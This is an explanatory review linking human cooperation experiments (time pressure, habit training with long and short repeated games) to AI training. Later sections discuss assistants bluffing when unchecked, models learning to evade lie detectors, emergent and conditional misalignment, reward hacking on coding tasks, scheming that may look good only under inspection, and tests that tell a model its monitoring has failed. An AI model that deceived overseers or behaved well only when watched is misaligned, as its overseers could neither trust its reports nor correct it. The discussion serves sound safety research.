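Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, argue that the usual experiments don't measure a first impulse, because participants can read the instructions for as long as they like and the ten seconds begin only on the next screen. Applying a habit from daily life may also take some thought, since a person first has to see that the new game resembles something familiar.

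They therefore put the instructions and the decision on the same screen and gave some people ten seconds to read, understand and choose, while others had to wait at least 30 seconds before choosing. The game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the organisers doubled whatever a player gave. Among the 837 people who passed a comprehension test afterwards, those with the ten-second limit cooperated about 11 percentage points less than those who had to wait. Among people new to such games, the gap was about 15 points.

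The weakness is that fewer people passed the test under pressure (355) than in the other group (482). Capraro and Cococcioni calculate that the result would lose statistical significance only if the 127 "missing" people would have given at least 60 percent of their money. They think this unlikely because average cooperation was well below half. But in public goods games, people who misunderstand the payoffs tend to contribute more, so removing them could make the hurried group look selfish. Someone who hasn't finished reading may also keep the money simply because it is already theirs.

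A second study used exhausting tasks instead of a clock. Before the game, some participants did a tiring exercise, such as one that required wrong answers, while others did an easy version. Across three such exercises and more than 1,100 people, exhaustion had no overall effect on cooperation. Capraro and Cococcioni report that it reduced cooperation only among newcomers. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021) also reports less cooperation when people had a second task to occupy their minds.

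These findings could fit the social heuristics hypothesis if people are selfish at first, recall a cooperative habit a few seconds later, and override it after longer thought. That version would be hard to refute, because one of the three stages could explain almost any effect of time pressure. To test it, researchers would need to predict when cooperation will rise and fall, then measure it under many time limits.

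### Training people to cooperate or defect

Time limits test whether reflection changes behaviour, but not whether the habit of cooperating came from settings that rewarded it. Peysakhovich and Rand tested the habit's origin directly in *Habits of Virtue*. They had people interact in the laboratory under a set of rules, then measured how those people treated strangers when the rules no longer applied.

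In the first experiment, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In every round, two cooperators earned 4 units each, two defectors earned 1 each, and someone who cooperated with a defector got nothing. The experimenters randomly assigned each session to one of two conditions.

In the long games, another round followed with probability 7/8, so a partnership lasted eight rounds on average. Defecting against a cooperator earned 5. Under the formula that Fehr and Henrich use, cooperation can then be worthwhile if the continuation probability exceeds 1/4, and 7/8 is well above that. In the short games, another round followed with probability 1/8 and defecting against a cooperator earned 6. The threshold was 2/5, so cooperation could not be worthwhile. Players in the long condition played 53 rounds with 10 partners, and those in the short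 condition played 51 rounds with 45 partners. The rounds took less than 20 minutes.

As intended, most people learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones. Because people who cooperate with one another earn more, and richer players might be more generous, the experimenters gave players in the short condition a larger sum at the start. These players ended the first stage with slightly more money than those in the long condition.

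Everyone then played four one-shot games: a public goods game, a trust game, a dictator game and an ultimatum game. They learned nothing about how their new partners had behaved earlier and saw no results until the end. The experimenters paid them for one of the games, drawn at random.

| Behaviour in one-shot games | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that dictators gave | 22.7% | 9.5% |
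| Share of the money that trustees returned | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Return that trustors expected, out of 150 units | 48 | 33 |

People who had played the long games also contributed more to the public good. Their ultimatum offers were higher too, but by less, perhaps because even a selfish proposer has a reason to avoid rejection. In the dictator game, people gave more than twice as much after the long games, a large difference for such brief training.

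The expectations in the last row suggest that players may simply have learned how others behave, which would be a simpler explanation than habit. This can account for some decisions but not for the dictators', since their recipients could do nothing. Dictators might still have thought that people in this laboratory were generally decent, or generally not, and wanted to treat them accordingly. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the dictator game online with 237 Americans. They made very clear to the dictators that the recipients had not played the earlier games and would receive only what the dictators gave them. Dictators who had played long games gave 27.4 percent, and those who had played short ones gave 16.5 percent. The gap was a little smaller than in the laboratory, but it persisted even though the dictators knew the recipients were outsiders.

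### Norms, habits and puzzles

In a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand repeated the training and then had people play games in which they could pay to reduce someone else's earnings. After the long games, third parties spent more to punish people who had been completely selfish towards someone else, and they punished more selectively. Peysakhovich and Rand take this as evidence that people had absorbed a norm and not only a habit of giving. A habit of choosing the kind option should not have made people more willing to punish.

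The results were less clear when players could punish members of their own group in a public goods game. The training had no significant effect on how much players punished those who contributed less than themselves. People trained in the short games showed some tendency to punish those who contributed as much as they did or more, but this could be chance. They agreed less with a survey statement that most people can be trusted.

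To find out whether reflection weakens the effect, Peysakhovich and Rand gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of mould doubles in size every day and takes 12 days to cover a loaf of bread. Asked how long it takes to cover half the loaf, many people say 6 days, but the answer is 11. In the first experiment, the training strongly affected generosity among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no reliable effect among the 31 who got all three right. The pattern was similar for punishment by third parties and for trust.

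This is the best support in these experiments for the idea that reflection undoes the habit, but it is indirect because the experimenters did not vary how much participants thought. People who solve such puzzles may also be better at arithmetic or quicker to see that the rules have changed. The effect of a long pause on someone who has just acquired the habit is therefore unknown, though the time-pressure experiments give little reason to expect it to be large.

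### How long does the habit last?

Peysakhovich and Rand measured one-shot behaviour immediately after the training, so they could not tell whether the effect would last until the next day. They point to two earlier experiments, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which people played games that rewarded cooperation and then moved on to games that did not. Cooperation dropped sharply at the change. It was somewhat higher in the first decision after the change than in later ones, and eventually hardly anyone cooperated.

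The same brief carry-over appeared when 168 people played 25 rounds of long games and 25 rounds of short ones, in one order or the other. When they switched from long to short games, cooperation fell only from 48 to 40 percent, then kept falling as people learned. When they switched from short to long, it jumped from 18 to 55 percent. In a dictator game, the same people gave about 25 percent before all these rounds and 19 or 20 percent afterward, whichever kind of game they had played last. If 25 rounds were enough to replace one habit with another, the last kind of game should have affected giving more, although playing both kinds may have cancelled the effect.

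The 25 percent that people gave before any training also provides a rough baseline, which *Habits of Virtue* lacks. It is close to what the Harvard participants gave after the long games and far above what they gave after the short ones. The short games may therefore have reduced people's existing generosity, while the long games left it roughly unchanged. This would fit the social heuristics hypothesis, since Peysakhovich and Rand expected untrained people in countries with strong institutions to behave like those in the long condition. However, the comparison is loose because the participants came from different universities and were thinking about different things when they gave.

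The evidence for carry-over is promising but thin. The first experiment had only six sessions, three in each condition, and people in the same session influenced one another, so its 96 participants were not 96 independent observations. The conditions differed not only in the length of the games but also in the number of partners and the temptation to defect. The online experiment reproduced the main result with a different population. Stagnaro and colleagues found a related effect, in which people gave more in a dictator game after a public goods game with central punishment than after one without it. Rand worked on all of these studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

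Other ways of rewarding cooperation have not always had the same effect. Peysakhovich and Rand cite an experiment by Bohnet and Baytelman in which communication, punishment or repetition increased trust almost entirely by changing what people expected from others, and if anything weakened their willingness to trust for its own sake. Bohnet and Huck found that people behaved much the same in a one-shot trust game whether they had previously played with one partner or with strangers. In contrast, Herz and Taubinsky found that experience of highly competitive markets made people care much less about fairness, and the effect lasted. Incentives can evidently make people kinder or only more careful, but nobody has established which incentives have which effect.

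A short-lived effect in the laboratory could still matter outside it. Most people return every day to colleagues and neighbours who reward cooperation, which constantly renews the habit, whereas a laboratory session is a single exposure. Frequent experience of anonymous games should weaken the habit. Rand and Kraft-Todd report that as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk became much more familiar with such experiments over two years, their cooperation under time pressure steadily declined.

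## Does training an AI system resemble the selection of a disposition?

Developers of AI systems also reward behaviour in one setting and then rely on it in another. A language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It first learns to predict text that people have written. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward. The training program then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the developers let people use the model, often in situations unlike those in training.

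*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as a kind of selection. A model contains many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. It need not involve a long-term goal, and could be, for example, a tendency to close every bracket opened in code.

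| Evolution of cooperation | Training of a model |
|---|---|
| Selection makes some genes more common | Updates to the weights make some behaviour more likely |
| Ancestral conditions | Training situations |
| Cues of a repeat meeting | Features by which the model can tell situations apart |
| A one-shot, anonymous game | A deployment setting where the trained behaviour earns nothing |

### Honesty where nobody checks

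Suppose an assistant in training gets questions it cannot answer, and can either admit this or bluff. The developers check 20 percent of its answers. A checked bluff earns 9 points less than an honest admission, while an unchecked bluff earns 1 point more because it sounds more helpful.

If the assistant can't tell which answers the developers will check, it has to treat them all alike. Honesty then earns an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point more per question. Training therefore favours honesty everywhere, although bluffing would have earned more in four cases out of five. Delton and colleagues found the same asymmetry between wasting a favour and losing a partner. If q is the chance of a check and L is the number of points lost when a bluff is checked, honesty is the better policy when qL > 1 − q, or q > 1/(1 + L). With L = 9, q has to exceed 10 percent. With L = 3, it has to exceed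 25 percent, so an assistant that has 20 percent of its answers checked would earn more by bluffing every time.

An assistant that can easily tell when the developers will check its answer scores highest by being honest in those cases and bluffing in the rest. It gains 0.8 points per question over one that is always honest, and the reward gives it no reason to be honest when no check occurs. Always being honest would still be the better policy if telling the cases apart lowered the reward by more than 0.8 points per question, for example because it took long reasoning and the developers penalised length.

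Most real cues would fall in between. The next table, calculated by hand, shows how often the best policy is honest in *unchecked* cases. It uses overlapping bell curves two standard deviations apart, as in the earlier examples with strangers.

| Points lost by a checked bluff | Cannot tell the cases apart | Unreliable cues | Can tell perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 28% | 0% |
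| 99 | 100% | 73% | 0% |

A heavier penalty produces more honesty in unchecked cases if the cues to whether a case will be checked are unreliable. No penalty makes any difference there if the cues are perfect, just as no length of relationship justifies helping someone who will certainly never return. Making checks harder to predict helps only if the penalty is large enough.

### From what pays to what a model learns

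This arithmetic identifies the policy that earns the most reward, but a model may not learn that policy. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, compared the highest-reward policy with the one that small language models learned. In one task, a model judged whether a program was correct. A test can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so the model received a fixed reward b for answering "correct", without any check. It received r for answering "buggy", but only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. A model that bluffed by calling a buggy program correct therefore always earned b.

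If the model finds a valid input with probability p, the honest answer earns more reward on average when pr > b. One coding model succeeded in 73.5 percent of its attempts before this training, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b for honesty to earn more. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics. The model never ended up mostly bluffing in training runs above the threshold, but it usually did in runs far enough below it.

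Just below the threshold, the result depended on whether improving could earn the model more reward. In the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two ways of rewarding honest answers, while a bluff always earned b. A real check rewarded an honest answer only if the model backed it with a valid proof. A lottery rewarded honest answers at random, at the same average rate as the real check at the start. At 95 percent of the threshold, all four models under the real check first bluffed more, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent honesty. Honesty collapsed in all four models under the lottery. The real check rewarded models for getting better at proving their honest answers, and those answers became worthwhile before the models stopped giving them.

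Training on one kind of case can also change how a model responds to another. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the reward for "buggy" to three times the threshold, two coding models learned to call about half of all correct programs buggy. In one of the logic-puzzle models, an update on one kind of puzzle initially shifted the answers to both kinds almost equally. So a model that can tell two situations apart may still learn the same response to both, at least for a while.

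The collapsed logic-puzzle models bluffed even though their internal activity still distinguished true from false. A simple classifier using that activity could rank a true case above a false one 92 to 99 percent of the time. Training had changed the models' answers without removing this distinction. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, also found that training with a lie detector could make models honest if the detector caught enough lies, but could otherwise teach them to evade it.

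### Goals that only coincided in training

The closest counterpart to the mismatch hypothesis in AI research is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Two papers from 2022 established the term. In one of them, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (first posted in 2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games slightly. In one game, agents needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, agents collected more than they could use, much as people overeat sugar. More varied training reduced such errors by giving agents a chance to distinguish the reward from things that usually accompanied it.

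The other paper, by Shah and colleagues, described how InstructGPT, an early language-model assistant from OpenAI, competently answered questions its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Shah and colleagues conjectured that the developers had rewarded the right behaviour but the model had learned a broader goal than they intended.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes planning towards the wrong goal from blundering in new situations. Greater skill reduces the blunders, but better planning may let a system with the wrong goal do more damage.

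A wrong goal can survive training because the situations that would expose it are rare. Suppose the wrong goal conflicts with the intended one in only one training situation in 1,000, where following the wrong goal loses 1 point. The average reward falls by only 0.001, which training may never correct. A method that scores a policy by its worst situation would count the full 1-point loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training can leave the wrong goal in place when it comes close to the highest average reward, but not when it comes close to minimising the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible result in a given situation. In experiments with simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest expected regret.

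Mismatch theorists can make the same argument about people. If our ancestors rarely had encounters that were both final and secret, helping in such encounters barely reduced their average reproductive success, so selection had little chance to remove the tendency to help.

### Narrow lessons that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the misbehavior appeared in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to a broader set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of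 this misbehavior disappeared.

The 2026 study also looked for the source of the effect and, in one open model, found a pattern of internal activity that had existed before the harmful training. Removing this pattern throughout the training reduced broad misconduct from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misconduct in up to 45.4 percent of answers. The narrow training appears to have strengthened a character that this model could already play. Such training can also reduce honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a model on risky financial data lowered its score on an unrelated honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

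Training good conduct in one area can also improve it in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual training with conversations about health in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The resulting model did better than one given only the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and scored 11.3 percentage points higher on average across all 19. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can do well only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, its score for not exploiting the flaw rose from 14 to 40 percent.

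This suggests that honesty might spread from checked cases to unchecked ones for the assistant in the worked example, even if the reward does nothing directly for honesty in the unchecked cases. But its honesty might also stay tied to cues. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

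They found the same pattern when 90 percent of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers were misaligned under standard questioning, but the rate was 25 percent when the instructions told it to format answers as code. Even the security-course examples had left a hidden effect in one model, which misbehaved when questions contained cues from them. A superficial feature of the situation can trigger a disposition unrelated to the task, as an ancestral cue such as a familiar accent can.

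Other results show that the spread is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's later answers from its internal activity before the narrow training. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), training on well-behaved examples increased misconduct, but mostly in the same domain. One model misbehaved in 31.2 percent of privacy tests after training on privacy, and in 13 percent after training on safety. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that training on insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produces models that make harmful recommendations. It also notes that researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread at all. Nobody can yet calculate from a reward alone how far a disposition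 will spread.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Before developers train a language model with rewards, it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which describes people who tell the truth when they could get away with lying. An assistant that is honest when nobody checks may be copying the norm it found in that writing. If so, it resembles a person in the cultural account more than a forager guarding against the loss of a partner.

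Yudkowsky and Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubt that an AI that copies human norms would come to hold them. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk themselves. Similarly, a model could imitate friendly people without becoming friendly.

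They also point to a difference in storage between genomes and models. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so making people care about honesty was a simpler solution. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns in those weights. If they are right, training is more likely than evolution to produce honesty only in situations where it is advantageous.

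*The behavioral selection model*, however, argues that training strengthens widely useful patterns more than narrow ones, because they help in more situations. This makes an elaborate list of exceptions less likely, but it does not guarantee honesty. The widely useful pattern could be to seek reward, which would also lead a model to bluff whenever it expected not to be checked.

Unlike evolution, developers choose what to reward. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding dogs, most of which seldom attack people unprompted. Quintin Pope argues similarly in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream, because ancestral environments had none, whereas developers can penalise conduct they don't want. This advantage extends only to conduct that developers can detect. In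 Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, the trouble began because no test could confirm one of the two answers.

A deployed model also differs in that its weights may stay fixed. If kindness to strangers lowers people's reproductive success, selection should be making it rarer, and people who often take part in anonymous games seem to lose the habit. A model with fixed weights can give a million honest answers without reward and be no less likely to answer honestly the next time. Bad dispositions persist in the same way, but selection continues between versions because developers test models and retrain or replace those that do badly. *The behavioral selection model* warns that this can favour good motives, but also motives that lead a model to behave well only under inspection.

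For a model, as for a person, whether something is a mistake depends on the standard used. An honest answer that nobody checks is a mistake by the standard of the reward, since a bluff would have earned more, but a success by the standard of what the developers intended. Whether it is a mistake by the standard of the model's own goal, if it has one, depends on what the model learned. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several candidates for that goal, including a high score, things that went along with a high score in training, and goals left over from learning to predict text. Developers who can't check everything are hoping for what the mismatch hypothesis would call a misfire, in which honesty persists where it no longer earns the most reward.

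### Strategic behaviour without a strategy

This bears on scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to serve its own goals. Training could make an assistant look like it is scheming by giving it two habits, being honest when there are signs that the developers are checking and bluffing when there are none. The assistant could have both habits without ever representing its overseers or planning to mislead them. Similarly, someone who helps strangers may act as if they were investing in future partnerships without thinking about the future at all.

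Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. According to *The behavioral selection model*, a model that wants reward, a schemer that behaves well to gain influence later, and a model with a patchwork of context-specific drives could all do very well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motives. A schemer would probably look for ways to gain power, whereas some models with patchwork drives would behave much as they did in training.

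Developers could try to use new information to find out why a model behaves well. They might tell it, in words that never occurred in training, that the usual monitoring has failed. If it starts to misbehave, it is probably using what it understands about oversight, since a habit tied to the old cues should not change. This resembles the proposed test of whether people respond to a printed probability or to an accent. The test on models is imperfect, because a habit may respond to the meaning of a message and a careful schemer may suspect a trap. Developers could also credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that only wants reward should accept, but one that wants to be deployed should refuse, because it would expect the developers to try to train the tendency away if it accepted.

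The analogy does not show that models never calculate. *The behavioral selection model* cites Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as a model that schemes to protect animal welfare in some contexts and harmlessness in others, although it rarely schemes overall. A model that reasons about its own habits could also turn them into a plan, and the follow-up essay acknowledges that the selection model leaves out such reflection. A disposition can also be dangerous without any calculation behind it, as it would be in a model that poisons fish recipes out of habit.

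### Is evolution a useful guide to training?

Soares defended the comparison on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using the example of sweet and fatty food. A small difference between what people pursued and what benefited them grew large once technology gave them new options. Soares expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail in a similar way.

Some leftover drives cause no trouble. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that selection also gave people hunger, which is now relatively cheap to satisfy. It proposes that developers satisfy AI systems' unintended but easily satisfied preferences, so that the systems have less to gain from evading control.

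*the evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 essay, rejects the comparison for two main reasons. First, evolution selects genomes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, whereas training shapes the finished network directly. Evolution's failure to specify an adult's goals through genes is therefore weak evidence that developers will fail. Second, researchers can now observe how trained models behave in new situations, so they no longer need such a distant comparison. One commenter replied that the underlying argument never depended on evolution. In the commenter's view, a high score in training does not reveal how the system achieved it, so it does not settle what the system will do elsewhere.

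The objection about brains also affects which account of human cooperation is relevant. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Steven Byrnes argued that evolution mostly produced a procedure for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this view with that of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's school, which gives such learning a smaller role. Cosmides and Tooby co-wrote the paper by Delton and colleagues that introduced the uncertainty model. If Byrnes is right, reinforcement learning has more in common with the social heuristics hypothesis than with the uncertainty model, and the closest human experiment is Peysakhovich and Rand's, which trained people with long and short games.

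Even that comparison has limits, since recent rewards don't usually seem to change people's values as much as narrow training changes models' values. Evolution still shows that useful dispositions can outlast the conditions that favoured them, but not how often this will happen in training. The error-cost argument doesn't depend on an analogy, because it applies to any process that strengthens whatever does well on average. Experiments on models are needed to find out how a particular model will extend what it has learned to unchecked cases.

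## What do AI agents do in games with no future?

Peysakhovich and Rand could test whether a habit outlasted its rewards because they had created the habit themselves. Most experiments on AI agents have no such training stage. Researchers describe a game to a language model in a prompt and ask for its move, which shows how the model plays but not whether its training ever rewarded cooperation with partners it met again. To show whether a disposition carries over from a setting that rewarded it, researchers have to train a model on one game and test it on another, and only a few have done so.

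### The last of ten rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games lasted ten rounds, and the prompts included this number. Cooperating in the tenth round can't lead to a later reward, so that round resembles a one-shot game, except that players can respond to what their partner did in earlier rounds. People typically cooperate in the final round 10 to 20 percent of the time.

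| Model | Cooperation overall | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 71.5% | 99–100% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI) | 1.5% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro evidently takes the end of the game into account, since it cooperated more than half the time in round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6's behavior is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

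Opus 4.6 could also have produced this result by responding to partners as it usually does. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner defected. If about 60 percent of its partners cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate in about 57 percent of last rounds at those rates. It would then resemble a strong reciprocator who moves second. Splitting its last-round choices by what the partner did in round nine would test this.

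Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against simple programmed strategies, with one game per combination, so their cooperation rates are imprecise. GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. It hardly ever cooperated, but this wasn't a response to its opponents' behavior, because it was already defecting in the first round, before any of them had moved.

Cooperation rates also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3. Newer models are therefore not consistently more or less cooperative, and the rates in the table are a poor guide to how later models will behave.

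### Changing the odds of another round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament, and the prompts stated this probability. Mutual cooperation earned 3 points, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5. By Fehr and Henrich's formula, cooperation can be worthwhile only if the continuation probability w is above 2/(3 − 1 + 2), or one half. It can therefore be worthwhile when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent (w = 0.9 or 0.75), but not when it is 75 percent (w = 0.25).

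At 0.25, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to defecting outright, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini switched to cooperating outright. GPT-4o mini's behaviour looks like a misfire, since cooperating could not benefit it. But nobody knows what in its training caused this, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

The models also explained their moves, often mentioning how soon the match might end, but they did not always use those odds correctly. In one match with w at 0.75, Gemini defected, citing the 25 percent chance of ending as a reason to prefer short-term points. Its opponent was playing a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, so Gemini could probably have restored cooperation.

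*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of information about future rounds by giving models identical records of past play. The models were told either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99 percent chance of another. The 21 models came from seven open families, each at three stages of training. The table shows average cooperation.

| Game | "This is the last round" | "99% chance of another" |
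|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 61% | 64% |
| Public goods game | 74% | 73% |
| Trust game | 74% | 75% |
| Shared-resource game | 44% | 59% |

The prospect of more rounds clearly increased cooperation only in the shared-resource game, where players decide how much to take from a common stock. The increase was 6 points for models that had only learned to predict text, 14 points after training on example answers, and 25 points after further training on preferences or rewards. These figures don't isolate the effect of expecting more rounds, because the prompts that promised more rounds also told models to maximise their long-run points.

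In a related public goods test, showing models records of earlier rounds lowered their contributions in a final round by 12 to 16 points on average. The records can't change how much a model loses by contributing in that round, so some models seem to keep responding to past behaviour when doing so is no longer useful. But the effect varied a lot between model families.

Other experiments found that the prospect of future rounds had a stronger effect on cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents play a donation game and can gossip about each other. The experiment varies the discount factor, which sets how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now and has the same mathematical role as w. Most models cooperated more as the factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, and the increase was clearest in models designed to reason at length. In the repeated trust game of *Interactive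 Benchmarks* (2026), cooperation was close to its highest when games lasted about 13 rounds on average. Longer games helped some models and hurt others. The shortest games lasted 3.3 rounds on average, so they were far from one-shot.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) instead varied whether players kept the same partner. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time when they kept the same partner for 100 rounds and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Most of the five small open models did not show this drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50 percent) than with a fixed one (28 percent).

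The models do not seem to have understood the game, so this is not good evidence that they are kind even when they have nothing to gain later. The prompt also listed the cooperative option first, so a model that always picks the first option would look like a perfect cooperator. In addition, the prompt described the models as humans with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

### First moves in a team tournament

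*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) adapted Efferson and colleagues' idea that repeated interaction and group competition promote cooperation best when combined. Six copies of one model played prisoner's dilemmas in three kinds of tournament. In the individual tournament, there were no teams and every agent played every other. In the rival-team tournament, agents were split into two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the combined tournament, they also played against their own team-mates.

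The next table shows how often agents cooperated in the first round with a new partner, whose name and team the prompt concealed.

| Model | Individual | Rival teams | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 seem to fit the theory. Cogito doesn't, but it also did worst on questions about how the game worked. Tonini and Galke call their measure one-shot cooperation, but they took it from the first round of matches that could continue, so the agents had a possible future relationship to protect.

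A difference in the instructions could explain the increase more simply. The goal in the prompt was the highest personal score in the individual tournament, but the highest personal and group scores in the combined tournament. Two of an agent's five opponents in the combined tournament were team-mates, and under the payoffs in the prompt, cooperating with a team-mate always raises the team's total. An unknown partner therefore had a 40 percent chance of being a team-mate, whose points counted towards the agent's own goal.

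The models' weights stayed fixed, so nothing evolved in this experiment either. It therefore can't test whether competition between groups stabilises reciprocity over generations, the question Efferson and colleagues' simulations addressed. It does show that a model's opening move depends on its expected opponents and the goal in its prompt.

### Does written reasoning make models selfish?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that writing out their reasoning before answering made language models less cooperative across several economic games, and less willing to punish those who broke norms. In repeated games, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 lowered cooperation across whole groups, even when some members did not reason explicitly. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods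 games.

Li and Shirado compare this to the time-pressure result of Rand, Greene and Nowak, which largely disappeared in replications.

The effect isn't universal in models either. Affonso's comparison includes two models with and without extended reasoning. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate, 39.3 and 39.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, and its "thinking" version 26.5 percent. The ordinary versions also wrote some text before choosing, so these pairs compare more reasoning with less. The results suggest that extra reasoning makes little difference to cooperation in a ten-round game, at least for these two models.

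Reasoning may help a model fit its behaviour to the payoffs rather than make it generally selfish. That could explain why reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, where contributing never raises a player's own payoff within a round, while in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* their cooperation rises most clearly when future payoffs carry more weight. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in a single-round game, so experiments have to vary the chance of another round to tell them apart.

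A model's written reasoning also differs somewhat from a person's second thoughts. A model that writes out a payoff table has begun a textbook analysis, and such analyses usually conclude that defection is the better choice. More reasoning may make the model more likely to follow the textbook to that conclusion, whether or not it had a cooperative habit to overcome.

### What carries over after training?

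Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 2, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiments, its opponent played tit-for-tat. They compared several rewards, including the model's own points, the two players' combined points, and a penalty for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. They then tested the trained models on four other repeated games.

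Models rewarded for their own points learned to defect, even though steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earned 3 points per round, while steady defection earned 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. They probably did so because training rewarded each move only with that round's payoff and gave no credit for keeping the partner cooperative.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the discount factor used in training determines whether cooperation can be a stable outcome. A repeated game therefore prepares a model for repeated dealings only if training counts rewards from later rounds.

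In the new games, models trained with the penalty still followed their rule, almost never defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. Models rewarded for combined points followed a cruder rule, cooperating nearly all the time, even in a game where the best combined result required defection.

This is a small, clear case of goal misgeneralization, and the payoffs explain why training could not prevent it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used, two cooperators earn a total of 6 points, a cooperator and a defector earn 4, and two defectors earn 2. Cooperating adds 2 to the total whatever the partner does, so "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" led to the same choices in training.

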